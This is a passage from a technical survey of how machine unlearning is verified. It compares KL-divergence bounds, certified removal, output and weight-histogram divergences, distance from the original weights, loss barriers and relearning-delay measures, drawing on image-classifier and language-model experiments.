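$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\right].$$

The logarithm measures how strongly a given set of weights suggests that it came from unlearning rather than retraining. It is positive if unlearning produces such weights more often than retraining does, and negative if it produces them less often. The KL divergence is the average of this value over weights produced by unlearning. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

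The comparison also works when hidden units can appear in any order. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, so both weight distributions contain all the orders in the same proportions.

### A definition that covers every attacker

Golatkar and colleagues start from what an attacker might do with the weights. A *readout function* $f$ is anything the attacker can compute from them, such as the error on cat pictures, the time the network takes to relearn cats, or a reconstructed image. Write $w$ for the weights after training, $U(w)$ for the weights after unlearning, $D$ for all the data and $D_r$ for the retain set. The method has forgotten, as far as $f$ can tell, if

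$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(U(w))\mid D)\;\|\;P(f(U_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)=0 .$$

Here $U_0$ is some procedure applied to the retrained weights. It is included because many unlearning methods add random noise, and a noisy network should be compared with a retrained network that has similar noise.

$U_0$ must not use the forget set. If it could, it might ignore its input and train a new network on all the data, and the two sides would then match even if the unlearning method did nothing.

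Setting every weight in both models to the same constant would reduce the KL divergence to zero, but it would also make the models useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore look for a method that minimises the loss on the retain set plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for more forgetting. A KL value means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

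Nobody knows which readout function an attacker will choose. A lemma in the paper removes the need to guess, because for every $f$ the divergence between the readouts is at most the divergence between the weights themselves. A small example shows why. Suppose training can end in only three places, A, B and C. Unlearned networks land there with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and retrained networks with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The divergence between the weights is

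$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2}\approx 0.25 \text{ nats}.$$

If the networks at A and B give the same outputs, an attacker who sees only outputs can distinguish only "A or B" from C. Those two outcomes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under both weight distributions, so the divergence between the readouts is zero. A readout can lose evidence by merging outcomes, but it cannot add any.

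A low divergence between weights would therefore limit what any test, including attacks not yet invented, could reveal about the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues also relate the divergence to mutual information. If the forget set is random and $Y$ is some fact about it, such as whether it contained a certain picture, then the mutual information between $Y$ and any readout of the weights is at most the average KL divergence.

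### Pairing runs that share a seed

The KL divergence between weight distributions is hard to measure. Even if a tester recorded only whether each weight was above or below some value, a model with a thousand weights would have about $10^{301}$ possible outcomes, and no feasible number of training runs would be enough to estimate their probabilities.

Golatkar and colleagues replace the two clouds with pairs of runs. With $s$ for the seed, their *local forgetting bound* is

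$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U(w)\mid D)\,\|\,P(U_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U(w)\mid D,s)\,\|\,P(U_0(w)\mid D_r,s)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side compares the results of training with and without the forget set from the same seed, averaged over seeds. This corresponds to an attacker who knows which seed the engineer used. Knowing the seed cannot make the attacker's task harder, so this average is never smaller than the true divergence.

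The bound can be much larger than the true divergence, though. Suppose a network has one weight and two equally likely seeds. Training on all the data gives a weight of 0 with the first seed and 1 with the second, while retraining gives 1 with the first and 0 with the second. The two weight distributions are identical, so the true divergence is zero. But the two weights for each seed differ by 1, so if the engineer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every result, the bound is 50 nats.

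The bound therefore brings back part of the problem that the distributions were meant to solve. It is tight only when two runs with the same seed stay close even though one is trained without the forget set, and the training stability experiments in the previous section suggest that runs starting from random weights often do not.

Golatkar and colleagues address this by starting every run from a network already trained on other data. They pretrain on CIFAR-100 before training on CIFAR-10, or on the faces of a hundred celebrities before the faces of ten others. The runs then share a starting point and have less time to diverge. The loss on the retain set hardly changed along a straight line between the weights of an original model and a retrained one, which suggests that the two had not moved far apart. As with the shared checkpoints in the previous section, the bound cannot cover what the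 network learned from the first dataset.

### The Gaussian form

With a fixed seed and no added noise, each weight distribution in a pair is a single point. If the two points differ, the distributions don't overlap, so the KL divergence between them is infinite; adding noise makes it finite.

Suppose one weight equals $a$ after unlearning and $b$ after retraining, and the engineer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both. At a value $x$ the evidence is

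$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{(x-b)^2-(x-a)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

When $x$ comes from the unlearned side, the average of $(x-a)^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and the average of $(x-b)^2$ is $\sigma^2+(a-b)^2$. The $\sigma^2$ terms cancel. If the noise is independent for each weight, the evidence adds up over weights, and

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_i\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

Each weight contributes half the square of its difference to the KL divergence, with the difference measured in standard deviations of that weight's noise. If one weight differs by 0.1 with noise of 0.1, and another differs by 0.02 with noise of 0.02, the divergence is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ nat. With ten times as much noise on both weights, it falls to 0.01 nats.

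These KL values correspond to success rates in a version of the earlier coin-toss game, in which the attacker guesses whether a network was unlearned or retrained. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the best possible attacker is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That gives 76% at 1 nat and 53% at 0.01 nats.

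The sum grows with the size of the network. If ten million weights each differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the total is five million nats, although no single weight reveals much. An attacker who knows both sets of weights can combine the ten million small differences and be practically certain which distribution a model came from.

When all weights receive the same noise, the formula reduces to $v^2/2\sigma^2$, where $v$ is the verification error between two runs with the same seed. The computable version of the KL criterion is therefore a squared weight distance scaled by the noise variance, computed for each seed and then averaged. If the noise differs across weights, some weights count more than others in this distance.

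Golatkar and colleagues choose that noise so that it does as little damage as possible. Suppose the loss on the retain set has curvature $c$ along one weight, and the expected squared gap to the retrained value is $g^2$. Noise with variance $s$ raises the loss by about $cs/2$ and leaves $g^2/2s$ nats. Minimising $cs/2+\lambda g^2/2s$ gives

$$s = g\sqrt{\lambda/c},$$

so a weight on which the retain set depends heavily gets little noise, and a weight that hardly matters to it gets a lot.

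Their full method first moves the weights towards the retrained ones and then adds this noise. For deep networks, they approximated the curvature by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to each weight, and kept only one number per weight. This approximation was too crude for the move but good enough for the noise, so they dropped the move and only added noise. Becker and Liebig later tested this version, called "Fisher forgetting". A "variational" version finds the noise by direct optimisation instead.

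### Logistic regression and deep networks

The small experiment comes closest to applying the definition directly. Golatkar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a class made up of two clusters of points, then tried to make it forget one cluster. The model had so few weights that they could train it a hundred times with different seeds and estimate both distributions directly. After the full method, including the move, the distributions overlapped almost perfectly and less than 1 nat remained. The method worked only because its formula accounts for training time. Training had stopped before it converged, so a simpler update that assumes convergence would not have been enough.

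For deep networks they computed the bound from same-seed pairs. They used a small All-CNN, a network made of convolutional layers, and a reduced ResNet-18. The data were CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten celebrities. The bounds, in thousands of nats, were:

| Forget set | All-CNN, Fisher | All-CNN, variational | ResNet, Fisher | ResNet, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
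| 100 images of one Lacuna-10 person | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| One whole Lacuna-10 person | 13.2 | 12.0 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
| 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class | 33.4 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 29.8 |
| One whole CIFAR-10 class | 458.1 | 371.5 | 235.4 | 234.8 |

The values are also uncertain. The bound requires an average over seeds. Golatkar and colleagues report means over three seeds in their results table, although their supplement describes using only one. The figure of 458 thousand has a standard deviation of 172 thousand. These values are estimates of an upper bound, and the true average over all seeds could be higher.

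### What thousands of nats can show

Learning whether one particular picture was in the training data gives at most 0.69 nats of information, so learning this for all hundred Lacuna-10 images gives at most 69 nats. The bound for that request is 3,300 nats, which is so far above 69 that a network within the bound could still reveal every one of those memberships. In the coin-toss game, a divergence of 3,300 nats between two Gaussian clouds would let the best attacker win essentially every time.

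But a large upper bound does not show that the information is there. Part of the total may come from the pairing of seeds, as in the two-seed example, and part from the noise, because the engineer computes its size separately for the original and retrained models. If the two variances differ by 10% in each of a million weights, this adds about 2,300 nats, even if the weights agree exactly. The true divergence may also be high without helping any real attacker. Golatkar and colleagues point out that their definition allows for someone who knows the whole training procedure and can simulate every possible run. They suggest restricting the definition to realistic readout functions.

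The bound can rule out wholesale copying. One of these images takes 24,576 bits uncompressed, or about 17,000 nats, and 3,300 nats is about 600 bytes. If the estimate is right, the Lacuna-10 network could not hold a hundred raw photographs beyond what the retain set reveals, though it could still hold a rough compressed version of one.

The variational method has a smaller upper bound on the leftover information than the Fisher method in most rows, but this does not prove that it leaves less information. Neither method edits the weights before adding noise, so the main term measures how far the original model was from the retrained one, relative to the amount of noise added. That term depends on the stability of training and the network's tolerance for noise, and it does not show that either method located and removed the information about the cats from the weights.

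More noise always lowers the bound, and its cost appears in the error rates. For the All-CNN on CIFAR-10 these were, in per cent:

| Model | Forget-set error, whole class | Retain-set error, whole class | Forget-set error, 100 images | Retain-set error, 100 images | Test error, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Retrained | 100 | 0 | 19.3 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Further training on the retain set | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
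| Raising the loss on the forget set | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Random labels | 88.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Hiding the class | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9.9 | 21.0 |
| Fisher noise | 100 | 2.6 | 23.3 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| Variational noise | 100 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 20.9 |

For the whole class, raising the loss matches retraining exactly on both errors. For a hundred images, raising the loss and training on random labels both leave the forget-set error at zero, the same as in the original model. Fisher noise gives a forget-set error of 23.3% on the hundred images, close to the retrained model's 19.3%, but the network also gets 8% of the images it was supposed to keep wrong, so some of the apparent forgetting is probably general damage. With variational noise, the network makes no more mistakes on the forgotten images than on the retained ones.

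Relearning separated the methods differently. All the baselines recovered quickly, while the two noise methods took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needed. This suggests that noise removed something the baselines left, although general damage to the model may explain part of the delay.

The bound gives no information about the baselines, because they add no noise and their same-seed divergence is infinite. A tester could add noise to the baselines' weights before comparing them, but the result would apply to the noisy networks, not the ones the methods produced.

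### Certified removal

Certified removal, like the guarantee for DeltaGrad, combines a proved bound on the distance with enough noise to hide that distance. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists certified removal among the methods with formal guarantees and credits it to a 2019 paper by Guo and colleagues, which used a Newton update to remove data.

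A Newton update uses the slope and curvature of the loss to jump towards its lowest point. With $L_r$ for the loss on the retain set and $B$ for the table of its curvatures at the original weights $w$, the new weights are

$$w_u = w - B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w).$$

If the loss is exactly quadratic, one jump lands on the retrained weights $w_r$. Otherwise it falls a little short, and strong convexity makes it possible to say by how much. Suppose the curvature is at least $m$ in every direction. The slope is zero at $w_r$ and must grow by at least $m$ per unit of distance, so

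$$\lVert w_u-w_r\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\nabla L_r(w_u)\rVert}{m}.$$

The engineer can compute the right-hand side without retraining. If the remaining slope is 0.0001 and $m$ is 0.01, the retrained weights lie within 0.01 of the current weights.

Noise then hides the gap. For a distance of at most $\Delta$, a standard result from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what a computation reveals about any one record, gives the formal $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee for $\varepsilon$ below 1 if the noise on each weight has standard deviation

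$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\Delta=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.097. The KL divergence is then $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, or about 0.005 nats, well below the 0.69 nats of information in whether a single record was in the training set.

The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee also accounts for rare failures that an average such as the KL divergence can hide. Suppose one deletion in a thousand goes wrong and leaves weights that retraining would produce one time in a billion. That failure almost completely exposes the person whose data was deleted, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition would require a $\delta$ of about 0.001.

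The argument holds only for a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Their curvature is zero or negative in some directions, so no positive $m$ exists. A slope near zero then shows only that the weights are at some flat point, and the retrained model may be at another one far away. The guarantee also assumes that retraining would reach the exact minimum, but engineers usually stop earlier. Even a valid bound on the distance might require too much noise. The noise of 0.097 in the example has a total length of about 3 over a thousand weights and about 300 over ten million.

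Like certified removal, the method of Golatkar and colleagues combines a Newton update with noise. On deep networks, however, they used only the noise, and they had to measure the distance from a retrained model, whereas certified removal would prove a bound on that distance.

One partial solution is to train the feature layers on public data, freeze them, and certify only a linear last layer, whose loss can be strongly convex. The guarantee then covers the data used to train the last layer, but not the data used to train the feature layers.

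### KL divergence between outputs

Papers on unlearning also report a "KL divergence" that takes two networks and no cloud of weights. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, cite Golatkar and colleagues for the measure, but what they compute is the divergence between the class probabilities of one unlearned and one retrained model, averaged over the forget set:

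$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_y p_u(y\mid x)\ln\frac{p_u(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)} .$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, and $p_u$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to class $y$. The randomness is now in the predicted class of each picture and no longer comes from the seeds. If the unlearned model gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and the retrained model gives it 70%, with the rest going to "dog", the picture contributes 0.12 nats.

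Despite its name, this is a black-box measure. A network that keeps all the original features behind connections of zero weight, like the one described at the start, can score exactly zero. The measure does detect differences in confidence that accuracy misses.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues used this KL divergence to evaluate methods for making a ResNet-18 forget 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The methods reset the weights that seem important to the forget set and then train on the retain set. Selecting weights by their importance to the forget set alone gave a divergence of 0.443 nats. Subtracting each weight's importance to the retain set first gave 0.380, the best result, and dividing by it gave about 0.48, the worst. On the membership attack, however, the two variants that divide were closest to the retrained model, within 0.6 points. The variant that subtracts was 4.2 points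 away, and the one that uses the forget set alone was 5.5 points away.

The KL differences are hard to interpret because all the values are relative to a single retrained model, and a second one trained with another seed would also differ from the first by an unknown amount. The retrained model was trained for 35 epochs and the original for 50, and the retrained model's test accuracy was about four points lower. Some of the divergence may come from the shorter training.

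Swapping the two models also changes the KL divergence, from 0.12 to 0.15 nats in the cat example. Newatia and colleagues avoid choosing a direction by using a symmetric version, which they average separately over the forget set and the retain set. The retain-set average favours methods that barely change the original model, as they note about further training on the retain set, which beat their own method on that measure. Their values for all eight baseline methods on ResNet-18 are identical for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, down to the standard deviations. At least one of the two sets of values is probably a copying error.

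### KL divergence between weight histograms

The other version that takes little compute uses the weights but discards their positions. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, make a histogram of all the weights in the unlearned model by size, make another for the retrained model with the same bins, and compute the KL divergence between the two. They warn that the result does not establish that the weights match one by one or that the networks behave alike.

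A four-weight network is enough to show why. The example in the previous section had input weights 3 and −1 and output weights 1 and 2:

$$f(x)=1\cdot\phi(3x)+2\cdot\phi(-x).$$

Use the same four numbers in another arrangement, with input weights 1 and 2 and output weights 3 and −1:

$$g(x)=3\cdot\phi(x)-1\cdot\phi(2x).$$

If $\phi$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then $f(1)=3$ and $g(1)=1$. The two networks compute different functions, yet their weight histograms are identical, so the divergence is zero. Harmless swaps of hidden units leave the divergence unchanged only because every rearrangement of the weights does. Randomly shuffling all the weights of a trained classifier could therefore destroy everything it had learned, and its divergence from the original would still be zero.

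The KL divergence can also miss a failure to unlearn. Weight decay and initialization largely determine the distribution of weight sizes, so an original model with nothing removed may have almost the same histogram as a retrained one. Small edits also barely change the histogram. Vahedifar and colleagues scored each weight's importance to the forget and retain sets, and found that only 0.06% of the weights in their networks were important only to the forget set. Changing all of those weights would move at most 0.06% of the histogram.

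The divergence also depends on the choice of bins, so two papers that use different bins can report different values for the same pair of networks. If one unlearned weight falls in a bin where the retrained model has none, the divergence is infinite unless the tester adds a small count to every bin or makes the bins wider.

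## Does distance from the original weights show that knowledge is gone?

Verification error requires a retrained model. A check that does without one compares the unlearned weights $w_u$ with the original weights $w_0$, which the engineer already has:

$$d=\lVert w_u-w_0\rVert_2 .$$

The formula is the same, but it now measures distance from the original weights, and a larger value is better. The idea is that if unlearning hardly moves the weights, a little further training can move them back. The displacement $d$ is therefore meant to predict resistance to relearning.

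### Displacement and recovery in image classifiers

The main evidence comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, whose unlearned classifiers regained accuracy on forgotten images after further training on the retain set alone. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then had it forget the 500 least typical of its 5,000 aeroplane pictures. A model retrained without those pictures classified about half of them correctly. When the forget set held typical or random pictures instead, the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly, so a relearning test had nothing to restore.

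Each of twelve unlearning methods had 100 passes through the data. The relearning test then trained each resulting model for ten passes on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures mixed in, and measured accuracy on forgotten pictures left out of that training.

Training on random labels, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers all moved the weights only a little. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's, and Circuit Breakers does the same with internal features. With all three methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures returned to nearly 100% after further training that included none of those pictures. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set moved them further, and less of the accuracy came back. A simple membership attack did not distinguish SCRUB from the retrained model. It was right 51.6% of the time on SCRUB and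 52.2% on the retrained model, both close to chance.

Siddiqui and colleagues then built methods that increase the displacement on purpose. "Weight distortion" adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone produces a displacement of about $0.02\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$. They compared it with further training on the retain set under weight decay, for different lengths of unlearning (all figures in per cent):

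| Method | Passes spent unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning on the retain set | Test accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight distortion | 10 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 89.9 |
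| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

One pass of weight distortion did better than a hundred passes of weight decay, but test accuracy fell by about three points. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of existing methods, because the researchers caused the displacement themselves. But the noise also overwrites the exact values of the weights, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from distance and how much from erasure. Neither method fully matched the retrained model, which stayed at about 50%.

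The pattern has exceptions. A method that directly maximises the distance resisted relearning in ResNet-18 but not in the larger ResNet-34 with the same settings. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it left forget-set accuracy at 84%, compared with 68% for the retrained model, so it had not matched retraining even before any attempt to reverse the unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once because they considered the differences large. Results can vary a lot with the training seed, so the ranking of methods with similar results is uncertain.

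### Loss barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity, the absence of a loss barrier on the straight line between two sets of weights. A tester mixes the weights in varying proportions,

$$w(t)=(1-t)\,w_0+t\,w_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and measures the loss of each mixture. The barrier is the greatest height of the loss above a straight line drawn between its two end values:

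$$B=\max_t\big[L(w(t))-(1-t)L(w_0)-t\,L(w_u)\big].$$

Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.1 on the retain set and the network halfway between them has a loss of 2.3, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The barrier $B$ is then at least 2.2. If $B$ is close to zero, the two networks are linearly connected, and a training program could move in a straight line from one to the other without the loss rising much.

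There was no barrier between the original model and the one SCRUB produced, and SCRUB was easy to reverse. A barrier separated the original from the retrained model and from the models produced by methods with some resistance to reversal. But a method designed to create a barrier gave less protection than the methods that increased distance. It produced a higher barrier than the others but moved the weights a fairly small distance, and its forgotten pictures came back on CIFAR-10, although it resisted well on CIFAR-100. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is the more reliable predictor.

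The barrier to the retrained model is also weak evidence about forgetting. Kwok and colleagues found barriers even between runs on identical data, where neither model had forgotten anything, while Golatkar and colleagues found almost none between original and retrained models that shared a pretrained starting point. Whether a barrier appears seems to depend largely on how early the two runs separate.

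The test has been even less useful for language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured the barrier for 46 unlearned versions of a Llama model with one billion weights. The barrier was zero for 42, including some that resisted relearning well. The other four came from one pruning method.

### Large distances without forgetting

Swapping hidden units can move a network's weights far from the original, and may well create a loss barrier on the straight line between the two sets of weights, without changing any output. No ordinary unlearning method would do this by accident, but a company could do it in seconds to pass a distance test.

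Random damage is a more realistic problem. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights in part of each layer of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. The noise used no information about what the model was supposed to forget. The results, with those of a pruning method that Chen and colleagues designed, were:

| Model | Displacement | Accuracy on cyberattack questions | The same after relearning | General knowledge score |
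|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no unlearning | – | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 53.5% | 74.0% |
| Their pruning method | 443 | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The noisy model has almost the same displacement as the pruned one, but it retained nearly all of its original knowledge. Its accuracy on the cyberattack questions did not rise under further training because there was nothing to restore, so it looks robust by both measures. In weight distortion, by contrast, training on the retain set followed the noise, and accuracy on the atypical pictures fell. Displacement can be informative only if the model has already passed a test of forgetting and still works on other tasks.

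### The forget-retain alignment gap

Chen and colleagues propose a score that depends on where the weights changed. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ in some layer of the original model, and let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the typical size of input $j$ on forget-set and retain-set text. The importance of the weight to each set is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\epsilon},$$

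where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij}$ for the squared change in the weight, the *forget-retain alignment gap* is

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

Suppose two weights each have size 1. The first weight's input has size 3 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the second weight's input has sizes 1 and 3. Then $F$ is about $(3,\tfrac13)$ and $R$ is about $(\tfrac13,3)$. Changing only the first weight gives a cosine of 0.99 with $F$ and 0.11 with $R$, so the gap is 0.88. Changing both weights equally gives 0.78 with each, so the gap is zero. Doubling the change doesn't affect the score, because a cosine ignores length.

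The reason to expect a link with relearning is in the gradient. A layer computes $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, so the slope of the loss for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j .$$

If input $j$ is zero on retain-set text, training on that text cannot change the weight $W_{ij}$, so an edit to that weight will remain. This argument is weaker when an attacker also has some of the forgotten text, because that text makes the input active again.

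Chen and colleagues therefore tested the score against the harder attack, one pass of training on the forget and retain sets together. They unlearned facts about fictitious authors from two Llama models, with one and three billion weights, using five methods and three sizes of forget set. After excluding any models that had stopped working, they had 30 checkpoints (saved models). They measured recovery as the rise in *extraction strength*. If a model must be given the first 30% of an answer before it completes the rest word for word, its extraction strength is 0.7.

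A useful predictor should have a strongly negative rank correlation with recovery, so that models with higher scores recover less:

| Checkpoints | Distance from the original | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| One-billion-weight model only | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Three-billion-weight model only | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| The 24 not made by Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

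The last row matters because the paper's pruning method chooses weights by nearly the same formula as the score, so it is bound to score well. Without that method, distance predicts almost nothing.

However, the individual scores that Chen and colleagues print do not reproduce the −0.74. Ranking the 24 checkpoints by printed distance gives −0.10, as reported. Ranking them by the printed gap gives about −0.3, and no way of breaking the ties created by rounding brings that below −0.4. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but it affects only the case for the new score, not the case against distance.

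Six of those 24 checkpoints come from another pruning method, and the other 18 come from diffuse methods, which change nearly every weight a little. Within the 18, the correlation calculated from the printed values is about +0.1 for the gap and +0.4 for distance, the wrong direction for both. For distance, this is probably because larger forget sets require more change and also leave more to recover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score is far better at separating pruning from diffuse methods than at ranking the diffuse methods. They also note that broader benchmarks, other languages and larger architectures remain untested.

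Comparing the two pruning methods at nearly equal distances gives better evidence that location matters. Under attack, extraction strength rose by 0.173 for the older method at a distance of 86, and by 0.079 for the new method at 89. The gap was similar at distances of about 120, though there the new method had also done more damage to the model's other abilities.

None of the methods kept extraction strength low for long. After ten passes of training on both sets, it reached 0.75 for the new pruning method and between 0.82 and 1.00 for two diffuse methods. A retrained model given the same ten passes reached only 0.37.

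*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also finds that the direction of change in a language model's internal features matters. Existing methods mostly alter the dominant directions, along which the features vary most, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes in the minor directions were harder to reverse.

### Forgetting along the way

The same distance from the original weights could mean a great deal of forgetting in one model and hardly any in another. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested language models at points along the line between the original and unlearned weights. Forgetting was not proportional to distance. For much of the way, the models behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only near certain points. Word-for-word recall fell before knowledge of the content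 did.

Cheng and Amiri also followed low-barrier paths between pairs of unlearned models. On one path, scores for forgotten and retained news text barely changed, while a measure of privacy leakage varied across its range from −100 to +100. Models in the same low-loss region can therefore differ greatly in what they reveal about their training data. An average of several models along such a path resisted relearning better than a standard unlearned model, although averaging does not push the weights away from the original. Cheng and Amiri attribute this resistance to a smoother loss around the averaged weights.

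Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, give a theory of when the weights leave the original minimum at all. They study methods that lower the loss on the retain set and raise it on the forget set at the same time. Consider one direction in weight space, and let $u_k$ be the displacement along it after $k$ steps. If the retain-set loss has curvature $h_r$ in that direction, the forget-set loss has curvature $h_f$, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to forgetting, then without the randomness of batches

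$$u_{k+1}=\big[1-\eta\big((1-\alpha)h_r-\alpha h_f\big)\big]\,u_k .$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and both curvatures equal to 1, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.96, so the weights return to where they started. If the retain set has no curvature in that direction, the factor is 1.03, and the displacement grows about nineteenfold in 100 steps. Chang and Khanna's theorems also account for the noise from random batches. The more the curvatures of different examples align, the harder it is for the weights to leave the minimum.

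Memorised examples should therefore be easier to forget, because whatever is peculiar to one image shares few directions with the others. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images so that the network had to memorise more. After 400 unlearning steps, the average forget-set loss was 1.4 with the least noise and 5.5 with the most, although results varied widely between runs. They tracked only the forget-set loss in this experiment, so some of the rise may be general damage. Siddiqui and colleagues' atypical aeroplanes were also largely memorised, but training on the retain set brought them back, so an example that is easy to suppress can also be easy to recover.

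The theory's weakest point is that it treats leaving the minimum as successful unlearning. It models the loss as a quadratic bowl and assumes that every training example has zero gradient at the bottom. Under these assumptions, the weights either return to the minimum or move away without limit, and moving away without limit makes the network useless. Chang and Khanna defend loss and distance as measures partly because they correlate strongly with the success of membership attacks. Thudi and colleagues found weak correlations for verification error, which do not support this defense.

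### Relearning delay

Instead of predicting relearning from distance, a tester can carry it out and measure how long it takes. Counting the steps until the loss reaches a fixed level throws away most of the curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the remaining loss at every step:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[L(w_t)-L^*\big].$$

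Here $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps of training on the forget set, and $L^*$ is the lowest loss that such training can reach. If $L^*$ is zero and the loss goes 3, 1, 0.2, 0, the delay is 4.2. If it goes 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, the delay is 9. But the delay is also 9 if the loss goes 8, 1, 0, 0, although that model recovers almost everything in one step. Making a model confidently wrong about the forget set can therefore increase the delay, so evaluations should report the starting loss too.

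Tran and Woo describe the measure as covering both weights and predictions. The weights enter through a bound. For a convex loss and a suitable step size, the delay is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\big[L(w_u)-L^*\big],$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget-set loss at the unlearned weights. A long narrow valley has a high ratio and takes many steps to descend. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the bound does not apply there. Distance from the original model does not appear in it at all.

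The experiments show that damage to the model can also cause a long delay. When the unlearning method SalUn was used to remove 30% of the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset from a ResNet-50, the delay was long, but accuracy on the retain set was only 57%, against 93% for the retrained model. Changing the step size from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ altered the delays slightly and mostly preserved the order of the methods, though some methods became hard to tell apart.

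The measure's designers also have an unlearning method, which raises the forget-set loss and mixes random noise into the weights to slow relearning. On Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adding this method to SalUn halved the rate of nude images, from 0.50 to 0.25, but shortened the relearning delay from 530 to 507. Tran and Woo attribute the shorter delay to Adam, the optimiser they had to use instead of plain gradient descent. If they are right, the delay depends on the attacker's training procedure as well as on the model, and a tester should try several procedures.

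### Which claims displacement supports

Distance from the original weights doesn't show that an unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one, because correctly unlearning typical pictures may take only a small edit, and a new random seed alone puts a retrained model far from the original. A large distance also doesn't show that no readable information remains. The noisy Qwen model still answered the questions, and reordering a network's neurons changes its weights without removing any of its knowledge.

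Distance from the original weights is limited evidence that a model will resist relearning. In small image classifiers that had already lost accuracy on the forget set, a small distance was a fairly good sign that the accuracy would return. In language models, distance correlated only weakly with resistance, and among diffuse methods greater distance went with less resistance. A tester who has the weights and the data can also test relearning directly. On the one-billion-weight Llama model, the shortest relearning attack took about half an hour on a single graphics card.

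## What does Fisher information say about forgotten data?

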